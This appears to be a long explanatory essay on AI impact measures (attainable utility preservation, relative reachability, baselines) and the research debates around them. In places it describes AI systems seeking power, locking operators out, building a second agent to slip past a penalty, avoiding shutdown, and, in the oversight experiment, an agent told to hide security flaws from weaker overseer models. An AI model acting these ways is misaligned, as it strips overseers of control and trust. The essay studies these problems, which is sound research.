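### The argument from people's sense of impact

In his later review of *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner blamed the confusion on his own teaching mistakes and said he was writing a series of posts, Reframing Impact, to correct them. The series starts from what feels like a big deal to people.

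Turner asks the reader to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus, and then receiving it with no idea what anything is made of. He predicts that the bonus feels equally important both times. However, someone who becomes convinced that only particles exist, and that love therefore can't, may lose all sense of what is a big deal, as Turner remembers doing himself. If impact depended on a fixed description of the world, he argues, this crisis should not have changed his sense of it. He concludes that the feeling depends on what people think they can attain, so nobody minds if stars that nobody can reach are jumbled, even though that is a huge change of state.

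He also considered the reply that impact might be people's ability to reach world states, weighted by how much they care about each. He called this his own theory with extra steps. The proposal is very close to the weighted form of relative reachability that Krakovna and colleagues had suggested, except that they measured the agent's options instead of people's. In her 2021 AXRP interview, Krakovna described relative reachability and AUP as variations of the same idea, and said she would be surprised if the best possible impact measure didn't involve options in some way.

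Turner's account of the feeling is plausible, although it rests on introspection and a handful of thought experiments. It is weaker as a criticism of relative reachability, because he acknowledged that nobody had proposed state-based theories to explain people's intuitions. Whichever account of the feeling is right, both penalties measure the agent's abilities, so a designer still needs a reason to think that preserving the agent's abilities will preserve people's.

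### Can a useful measure ignore human values?

In September 2018, Turner listed "value-agnostic" among the properties that AUP satisfied. *Towards a New Impact Measure* defines a quantity as value-laden if an agent can't reliably work it out without a lot of complicated information about human goals. Turner argued that if an action is objectively a big deal, the reason must be fairly simple. Many other goals would then share that reason, so a penalty covering many goals would apply to the action.

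That argument works better for disasters than for household accidents, because losing the electricity supply hinders nearly every goal, while breaking a vase affects only goals that involve the vase.

The question came up again in April 2019. Oliver Habryka, explaining a grant to Turner, had written that he thought work on impact measures was very unlikely to make much concrete progress on the core problems of AI alignment. Turner asked other researchers why they were pessimistic and promised not to argue back except to clarify. *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (Barnett, 2019) called the resulting thread the most comprehensive collection of critiques from the community.

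Krakovna contributed three worries, in decreasing order of concern.

Krakovna's greatest worry was that a measure designed without information about human values would mostly respond to irrelevant details, such as heat, air currents and the positions of air molecules. In the earlier example of AUP with random rewards, breaking a vase lowers the best attainable reward by 0.17 on average, from 2/3 to 1/2. If the description also includes 1,000 patterns of air, any of which the agent can bring about, the average loss is only 0.0005, from 2000/2001 to 1000/1001, so breaking the vase adds almost nothing to the penalty. An agent that can't perceive air molecules avoids this problem, but Krakovna pointed out that limiting an agent to human senses could also stop it from noticing poisonous gas.

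Krakovna also worried about butterfly effects. Taking a different route to work may change which people are eventually born, so strictly speaking no action has a low impact. She thought people get around this by holding themselves responsible only for effects they could easily have predicted. An AI system with the same exemption might deliberately use long chains of events to achieve its goals, because their effects wouldn't count towards its measured impact.

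Krakovna was less concerned about chaos, which makes every action irreversible, including doing nothing. An agent can never reach the exact states that would otherwise have followed, but it can still keep options open. Breaking a vase makes it harder to satisfy a goal of having vases around, whatever else is different about the world. She expected the problem to disappear if designers could find auxiliary goals that didn't depend mainly on irrelevant details.

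She wrote that if any of these problems remained, the penalty would apply to harmless and harmful actions alike, and designers would have to give up a lot of usefulness for safety. She thought it would be most informative to test impact measures outside gridworlds, for example on Atari games.

But she didn't think a measure had to be value-agnostic, only easier to design than a system that learns human values in general. The Berkeley algorithm that infers people's wishes from the state of a room already seemed to her to qualify, since it needs no human input. Designers might also choose auxiliary goals that reward a broad sample of what people care about, and hope the penalty generalises to the rest.

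Turner replied that AUP, as he proposed it for the real world, doesn't reward states, so different arrangements of air molecules wouldn't by themselves change what the agent does. He asked what would happen if AUP used a single auxiliary reward, equal to 1 while the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise. Krakovna agreed that her worry about irrelevant detail didn't apply to that reward.

This was a significant concession, but it concerns only the agent's power. A reward for staying switched on requires no knowledge of human values and no list of objects. It also gives the agent no reason to spare a vase, because breaking every vase leaves the agent just as able to stay on. Turner could therefore use this reward in a measure that limits power without relying on human values, but Krakovna could not use it to prevent side effects, which was her aim.

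Daniel Filan, who later interviewed both of them on AXRP, raised a related objection in the thread. He thought that choosing auxiliary rewards amounts to choosing how to describe the world. If that description differs too much from the human one, he argued, either the agent can do nothing useful or the penalty misses harm. Once designers have a description that matches human values, they might as well teach the AI those values directly. Turner asked whether he had a central example of the failure in mind, and Filan said he did not.

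Krakovna credited Shah with the conclusion she had reached by 2021, that a value-agnostic measure probably can't be useful. She mentioned an example from Armstrong, in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. If it is ordinary water, people may not care, but if the water is special in some way, they will. Reachability alone can't tell the robot which bucket it has knocked over, unless the description of the world includes what makes the water special. (Krakovna wasn't sure how much she liked the example.)

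She hoped that the agent would gain much of this knowledge in training. A household robot would learn to recognise the objects involved in its tasks, and designers could define the impact measure over those learned features. She hadn't really tried this herself and wasn't sure how hard it would be. In the AXRP interview, she also raised the objection that an impact measure which has to learn human preferences may be no easier to build than a system that learns them in general, and she wasn't sure how to answer it. One possible advantage was that people could inspect a separate low-impact term in the reward function more easily than a single learned reward.

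The two of them therefore disagreed about how much designers must know about human values before a penalty works outside a toy world, which is a question of fact. Vaniver, another contributor to the thread, found the difficulty useful because he had learned from relative reachability how much human judgement goes into a description of the world before any statistical measure over its states means anything. He suggested that asking people how two scenarios differ, instead of which is better, might be another way to teach an AI what they value.

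### Is limiting power the aim?

The original idea behind AUP was that an agent which preserves its ability to pursue many goals would stay able to do what people really want. By August 2019, Turner had rejected that reading of his work. In a comment on Barnett's survey, a reader summarised AUP as keeping as many goals as possible achievable, in the hope that the human one is among them. Turner answered that a thief who has stolen your television could easily give it back, but that doesn't mean you can get him to do it. He now called the version of AUP that covered all possible goals "a total red herring". He wanted an agent that achieves its goal without acting to gain or lose power.

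DeepMind's summary, *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, suggests instead that it may be hard to guarantee that an agent learns to pursue the right goal, but easier to maintain its ability to pursue that goal. It describes this as a possible route to "a minimalistic form of value alignment". The thief is a problem for this approach because an agent that has locked its operators out of the building may still be able to do what they want, but they may have no way to make it do so.

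Krakovna and Turner disagreed about what an impact measure should aim to prevent. Krakovna focused on unnecessary damage and counted catastrophes as extreme cases of it. She said on AXRP that if an AI told to make paperclips turns the Earth into paperclips, the loss of the Earth is a side effect. She treated limits on power as an optional addition, which designers could make by penalising gains in power, though the AI would be less useful as a result. Turner focused on how people could lose control of an AI, either because it made what they want infeasible or because it became too powerful for them to correct. He conjectured that badly specified goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an agent reasons to seek power. If so, designers could remove most of the danger by removing those reasons, without having to tell the agent which things, such as vases, it shouldn't break.

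Turner used three plans to illustrate what the penalty should target. In the first, an agent makes ten paperclips a day. In the second, it still makes ten a day but also takes over the planet and runs a conglomerate capable of producing millions. In the third, it takes over the planet and makes the millions. Turner wanted the penalty to distinguish between the first two plans, even though they produce the same number of paperclips.

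Shah doubted that the target was clear enough. Turner had compared it to telling a factory manager to make lots of paperclips without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, lengthen the working day, or switch to steel that causes fewer defects. Turner agreed these were good questions but still thought there was a natural idea behind the instruction.

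Shah also questioned whether limiting the agent's abilities would protect people's. By Turner's theory, an AI harms people by changing how well they can pursue their goals. But the penalty that Turner now favoured measured how well the AI could pursue its own goal, which is assumed to differ from theirs. Limiting the AI's ability to pursue its goal protects people's ability to pursue theirs only if both depend on how much power the AI has. Shah accepted that keeping the AI's power low would probably work, but he didn't believe this penalty would do that unless it was so strong that the agent did nothing. A commenter on Turner's 2018 post had already described a way around AUP, in which the agent builds a second agent to take power on its behalf while its own measured abilities stay the same.

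### Does preserving options encourage an agent to seek power?

After Krakovna's interview, a listener raised the opposite concern, that relative reachability might push an agent to seek power by rewarding it for preserving reachable states. Turner uses "power" to mean roughly having many options, and had by then proved theorems about when the best policies for most goals tend to keep options open. The listener argued that even with an inaction baseline, the agent would prefer whichever action eliminated fewer of its options.

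Turner himself defended relative reachability against this. It penalises only the loss of states that the agent could have reached from the baseline, so it gives the agent no incentive to collect as many options as it can. Suppose the agent could reach 1,000 states by doing nothing. One action keeps 950 of them and adds none, while another keeps 900 and adds 50,000 new ones. A decrease-only penalty is twice as large for the second action, even though that action gives the agent far more power. A penalty on absolute differences makes the gap much wider, because it also counts the 50,000 new states.

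The defence is sound, but it shows only that relative reachability doesn't encourage the agent to gain power. A decrease-only penalty still lets the agent take power whenever its task makes that worthwhile, as long as it loses no options.

The defence also depends on the baseline. An agent with the starting-state baseline has a reason to stop people from using things up, and it could do so by controlling them. Krakovna asked AXRP to add a warning that an agent that still has an incentive to interfere may try to gain control of its environment, to keep it stable and prevent people from eliminating options.

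### Is low impact what people need?

Several other researchers doubted the aim itself. Paul Christiano, whose concerns Turner quoted at the start of the April 2019 thread, expected the world to go wrong gradually, as AI made it change faster than people could follow. People would then need AI systems to help them make agreements and improve institutions, and he couldn't see how the bad outcomes involved more objective impact than this intended help. He thought low impact made sense only if people already knew how to transform the world quickly, had all decided not to, and feared doing so by accident.

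Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, preferred methods that stop an AI from pushing any goal too hard. An agent with an impact penalty still optimises as hard as it can, so it will look for gaps in the penalty. He added that a slightly wrong penalty could make an AI behave worse than no penalty would. This happens in the conveyor belt example, where a badly chosen penalty leads the agent to break a rescued vase that it would otherwise have left alone.

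Wei Dai, another contributor, thought AUP aimed to prevent catastrophes because ordinary side effects were too complicated to capture. An AI that was safe only because of AUP would then be unsuitable for everyday jobs such as inventing a better widget. People would have to reserve it for work that reduced the risk of a global catastrophe, where some lesser damage might be worth accepting. He added that researchers often don't make clear whether they want an AI that is safe for general use or just safe enough for such work, which confuses other researchers and policymakers.

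## Has later work removed the need to choose a baseline?

So far it has not. Since 2020, researchers have derived the impact penalty from new premises, trained agents with it in much larger worlds, and applied it to language models. All of these methods still compare the agent's behaviour with some default, though in several of them the default is now chosen in a part of the method where it is easier to overlook.

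### Rewarding the agent for keeping future tasks possible

In the 2020 paper that recommended returning to the inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues argued that side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. If it breaks a vase while carrying a box, it can't put flowers in the vase afterwards. They therefore gave the agent an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. The designer has to specify the possible future tasks but doesn't have to define a side effect.

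Each future task i asks the agent to reach one goal state. In state s, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

Here F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Vᵢ(s) is the discounted reachability of its goal from s. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s. Otherwise it is 1 − γ, which the paper treats as the chance that the current task stops at any given step. The paper makes every state an equally likely goal, so the sum is the average reachability of all states.

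This formula has no baseline, and it brings back the problem of the diner's sushi. The paper's smallest example has two states, with a one-way path from the first to the second. Suppose the first is a full dish, the second is an empty one, and the diner eats if the agent does nothing. The table gives the total extra reward over an endless episode, with γ = 0.9, β = 1 and both goals equally likely.

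| What the agent does | No baseline | With a baseline policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the diner eat | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| Keeps the dish from the diner | 0.950 | 0.500 |

Without a baseline, the agent does better by keeping the dish, because both future tasks then remain possible. It would leave the diner alone only if the task that needs an empty dish were at least ten times as likely as the one that needs a full dish.

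In the remedy, shown in the right-hand column, the designer supplies a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and the algorithm runs it from the start for as many steps as the agent has taken. The algorithm then calculates the reward for a future task as if two agents were attempting it, one from the agent's present state and a reference agent from the state the baseline policy has reached. The reward comes only when both are at the goal, so if they need n and n′ steps, the task is worth γ to the power of the larger number.

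In the baseline run, the diner has eaten, so the reference agent can never complete a task that needs a full dish, and keeping the dish earns nothing for that task. Keeping it also leaves the agent one step further from the empty dish, so its total falls slightly below that of an agent that does nothing.

### A formal definition of interference

Earlier papers had explained interference through examples. Krakovna and colleagues defined it by setting the task reward to zero, so that the agent has no legitimate reason to do anything. Let W(π) be the total extra reward that a policy π then earns from the starting state. There is an incentive to interfere if some policy π satisfies

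W(π) > W(π′)

where π′ is the baseline policy.

They proved that the version with a reference agent never creates such an incentive in a deterministic world. The larger of n and n′ is always at least n′, so no policy can earn more for any future task than the baseline policy, for which n equals n′.

That argument holds for every baseline policy, including a bad one. If the designer chose "take the sushi" as the default, leaving the sushi alone would count as interference. The theorem therefore guarantees that an agent without a task has no incentive to depart from the default, but it doesn't establish which default the designer should choose. The paper describes that question as "outside the scope of this work". The definition also doesn't cover offsetting. An agent that rescues a vase, collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt can pass the test, because the test removes the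 task reward, and without that reward the agent has no rescue to undo.

The restriction to deterministic worlds matters too. In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent shouldn't restrain the person, and it shouldn't break the vase when the person leaves it intact.

Suppose the random events in the reference run are independent of those in the agent's run, and ignore discounting. If the agent does nothing, the vase has a 90 per cent chance of surviving in each run, so the chance that both agents can complete a task with the vase is 0.81. Guarding the vase raises that chance to 0.90, which gives the agent a reason to interfere. If the two runs share the same random events, the chance is 0.90 whether or not the agent guards the vase, so it no longer has that reason. The paper's preferred solution is to make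 the runs share a random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its chance events, but it leaves open how to do this outside a simulator.

### What the experiments tested

The researchers used five gridworlds. Sushi and Box also appear in the earlier studies, and in this version of Vase, the vase stands on the shortest path. In the remaining two, the agent collects two or three coins among the same number of boxes. It can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into places where it can't retrieve them. A coin disappears when the agent collects it, so the task itself is irreversible.

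The table gives the average number of times per episode that the agent interfered (on Sushi) or caused a side effect (on the other boards). The "exact" agents computed the future-task reward directly, while the "network" agents estimated it with a neural network that takes a state and a goal as inputs.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
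| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, no baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The baseline made a difference only on Sushi, the one board where something happens without the agent. The network was less reliable than the exact method but removed between 65 and 88 per cent of the side effects.

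The agents also got similar results without a perfect simulator. Instead, they recorded what happened when they took the no-op in a given state, and assumed that nothing would change in states where they hadn't tried it.

None of the boards contains a rescued object to put back or a front door to close, so these experiments didn't test the paper's worked example. The paper's recommendation to run the baseline from the start of the episode therefore rests on that example rather than on experimental results.

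### How different is this from relative reachability?

The authors noted that in a deterministic world their reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. Rohin Shah worked out the relation in more detail. For any two numbers a and b, the smaller of them equals b − max(b − a, 0). If a is the reachability of a goal from the agent's state s, and b its reachability from the baseline state s′, averaging over all goals gives

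future-task value = average reachability from s′ − d_RR(s; s′)

where d_RR is the relative reachability penalty. The new reward is therefore the old penalty plus a term that depends only on the baseline state.

With the starting-state or inaction baseline, the agent cannot alter s′, so the extra term has no effect on its choices. The stepwise baseline starts from the agent's own previous state, so the agent can raise the term by keeping many states reachable. In the example of the two dishes, without discounting, the average reachability is 1 from a full dish and 1/2 from an empty one. If the agent takes the dish off the belt, every later baseline state contains a full dish and the term stays at 1. The future-task reward therefore gives the agent a motive to keep states reachable, which relative reachability with the stepwise baseline does not.

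This is another reason, besides the front door example, to run the baseline from the start when using future tasks. It also means that designers can't combine this reward with any baseline they like, although the earlier division into independent design choices had suggested they could.

Shah found one other difference, in how the two methods treat time. Suppose the agent's first move destroys half of its options. Relative reachability subtracts β/2 at every step until the episode ends, so the agent has an extra reason to hurry. The future-task reward gives each step before the last a weight of 1 − γ and the last step a weight of 1. After discounting, these weights add up to 1, so the agent loses β/2 in total however long the task takes.

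The 2020 paper gives relative reachability a better justification but keeps its baseline. It also leaves the designer to choose the probabilities F(i). If the only possible future task is to return to the starting state, the formula without a baseline becomes the old reward for reversibility. The choice of tasks can therefore introduce a comparison with the starting state even when the designer has named no baseline.

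### AUP in SafeLife

In the same year, Turner and colleagues at Oregon State tested AUP in SafeLife, a video game built on Conway's Game of Life. In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and the number of its living neighbours determines whether it survives, dies or comes to life. SafeLife adds an agent that can walk around and create or destroy cells. No cell next to the agent can come to life or die, so the agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking past.

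The group kept the stepwise baseline in its simplest form, without inaction rollouts, so it needed no simulator during training. The auxiliary reward also came from experience:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while recording what it saw.
2. A neural network learned to compress each observation into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward.
3. A second network spent a million steps learning the Q-values for that reward.
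4. The agent trained on its task for another 3.9 million steps, while the penalty weight rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1.

The tasks were to create grey cells in marked areas or to remove red ones. The hidden score measured how much the agent had disturbed green cells, which did not affect the task reward. The table compares AUP with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

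| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These are good results for a single auxiliary reward that nobody designed, although the agents were tested on the boards they had trained on. In a separate trial with a new board in every episode, one setting of AUP earned almost the same reward as the unpenalised agent, with about a fifth fewer side effects. The results were sensitive to the penalty weight. On the first task, raising its final value from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the average reward from 30.9 to 12.1, and at 5 the agent stopped moving.

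The study also tested a penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value. On two of the three tasks where nothing changes unless the agent acts, this penalty prevented more side effects than AUP, but the agent earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent trained with this penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward. The earlier argument about baselines predicts this failure, though the two methods also used different deviation measures.

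The researchers also used a baseline for grading, comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have existed if the world had evolved without the agent. They trained with the stepwise baseline but graded against inaction from the start of the episode. The inaction baseline is fairly safe here because the score counts only green cells, which no task requires the agent to change. An agent therefore couldn't raise its score by undoing its own work on the grey cells. But this works only because the researchers decided in advance which cells belonged to the task.

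### Does the baseline need to know the task?

Lindner and colleagues argued in 2021 that designers may need this kind of knowledge in general. They divided what people want into a task part and an environment part, and treated an impact penalty as a rough substitute for the environment part. A designer usually rewards a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase leaving the belt. The designer doesn't separately reward the consequences that made the task worth doing, such as an intact vase tomorrow, because there are too many to list. A penalty designed without knowledge of the task then counts those consequences as damage.

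To distinguish these consequences from real side effects, a method needs information about what follows from completing the task. Their causal graph was meant to supply it.

Lindner and colleagues' view conflicts with the future-task paper, in which Krakovna and colleagues deliberately made the baseline independent of the task. Lindner and colleagues also wanted the baseline to represent a safe policy that harms neither the agent nor its surroundings, while Krakovna and colleagues wanted it to represent what happens by default, however bad. For a cleaning robot, standing still is both safe and the default, but in a moving car, doing nothing is the default and isn't safe.

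Even a baseline that took the task into account wouldn't determine which changes are bad. Lindner and colleagues described an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised according to the mass of waste it produces compared with an idle plant. The system would choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more oxygen. They suggested that a high penalty could instead prompt the system to ask its designer for advice, which would leave part of the judgement to a person.

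### What counts as doing nothing in recent work

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, considered all three original baselines and chose the stepwise one. Their penalty uses AUP's random rewards but counts only losses, so it combines Turner's baseline with the DeepMind group's preferred function. They tested it on boards based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a drowning child.

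When an empty vat stood on the shortest path, the agent left 4 per cent of vats intact without the penalty and 99.5 per cent with it. When a person was trapped in the vat, the agent without the penalty freed them 98.7 per cent of the time, but only because the vat was in its way. With the penalty, it freed them 0.3 per cent of the time. The person is also trapped in the baseline, so the agent is penalised for smashing the vat but not for leaving them there.

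Tong and colleagues brought rescues back to 99.8 per cent by adding a separate reward for improving the other person's prospects. They did not change the baseline, and the new reward also compares each action with the no-op.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) models a single round in which an assistant can disable its off switch and act, wait for a human to decide, or shut itself down. None of these options amounts to doing nothing, so he adds a purely symbolic no-op that leaves the world exactly as it is. The penalty is the average change in the expected value of several auxiliary goals, calculated from the assistant's beliefs before and after the move.

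Nayebi measures impact against an action that freezes the world, rather than against an agent that waits while the world carries on. In effect, he compares the new state with the previous one, which is the baseline Turner had rejected because it encourages an agent to avoid shutdown. Nayebi can use it because he doesn't rely on the impact penalty for shutdown. Waiting for the human earns a reward weighted so heavily that the impact penalty and the task together can't outweigh it. The world also has little time to change by itself in a single round. Over a longer period, the same comparison would treat a diner eating a meal as a change the assistant caused.

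Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, carry AUP's formula over to language models. A strong AI agent proposes several actions, and a panel of weaker models, the overseers, scores each one. The penalty for action a is

Δ(s, a) = Σ | qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀) |

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a baseline action. The system picks the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U is the agent's own rating of the action. After each action, a controller adjusts λ:

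λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if not, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η is the step size. With α at 0.10 and η at 0.3, λ rises by 0.27 after a harmful action and falls by 0.03 after a harmless one, so it has no net change when one action in ten is harmful. The paper proves that the long-run rate of harm can't exceed α, provided the baseline action never does harm and the overseers' scores distinguish it from every alternative.

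In the main experiment, an agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real programming problems. Half the time, the most thorough patch contained a security flaw that the agent had been told to hide. The patch written with the least effort served as "doing nothing".

| Method | Flawed patches used | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the least-effort patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Penalty with α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% |
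| Penalty with α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method keeps to its target well, but at α = 0.10 it solves only a few more problems than the baseline does. This may be partly because the formula uses absolute differences, so it penalizes a higher score as much as a lower one. Suppose ten overseers each give the least-effort patch 0.6, a careful patch 0.9 and a suspicious patch 0.3. The careful and suspicious patches both get a penalty of 3. This is the old argument about whether to penalize gains as well as losses, except that a gain here means the overseers like the patch better.

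Overman and Bayati's baseline changes with the setting. In text adventures that offer no way to do nothing, they use the available choice with the fewest ethical violations. The same language model that plays the game counts the violations in separate calls, under 13 headings, so the baseline already includes a good deal of human judgement about right and wrong. In a gridworld inhabited by animals, the baseline is to stay put. Harm there depends on how many animals are in the cell where the agent ends its move. Because new animals keep appearing, staying put can also do harm, contrary to an assumption in the proof.

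Four rules for choosing the baseline patch, tested with a target of 10 per cent, gave rates of flawed patches between 9.8 and 11.1 per cent. The paper concludes that the method doesn't need anyone to specify the ideal baseline. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the controller changes λ until the rate is close to the target whatever the baseline is. A bad baseline would affect the number of problems solved, which the paper doesn't report for this comparison. The controller can also respond only to harm it has observed, and the paper accepts that this makes the method a poor fit for very rare catastrophes.

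The most recent of these papers, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, uses a baseline to judge an agent rather than to train it. The baseline is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The paper models that world with a separate rule for how things develop in the agent's absence, so it doesn't have to define what doing nothing would mean for a moving car. A second reference point, called orthogonal value, is the worth of a course of events unrelated to what people want. If the world without the agent is worth 100 and the unrelated one is worth 0, an outcome worth 99 might involve a broken vase, while an outcome worth 10 means the agent has destroyed nine tenths of the value people would have had. A designer couldn't use this measure as a penalty, because calculating it requires people's true preferences and a forecast of the world without the agent.
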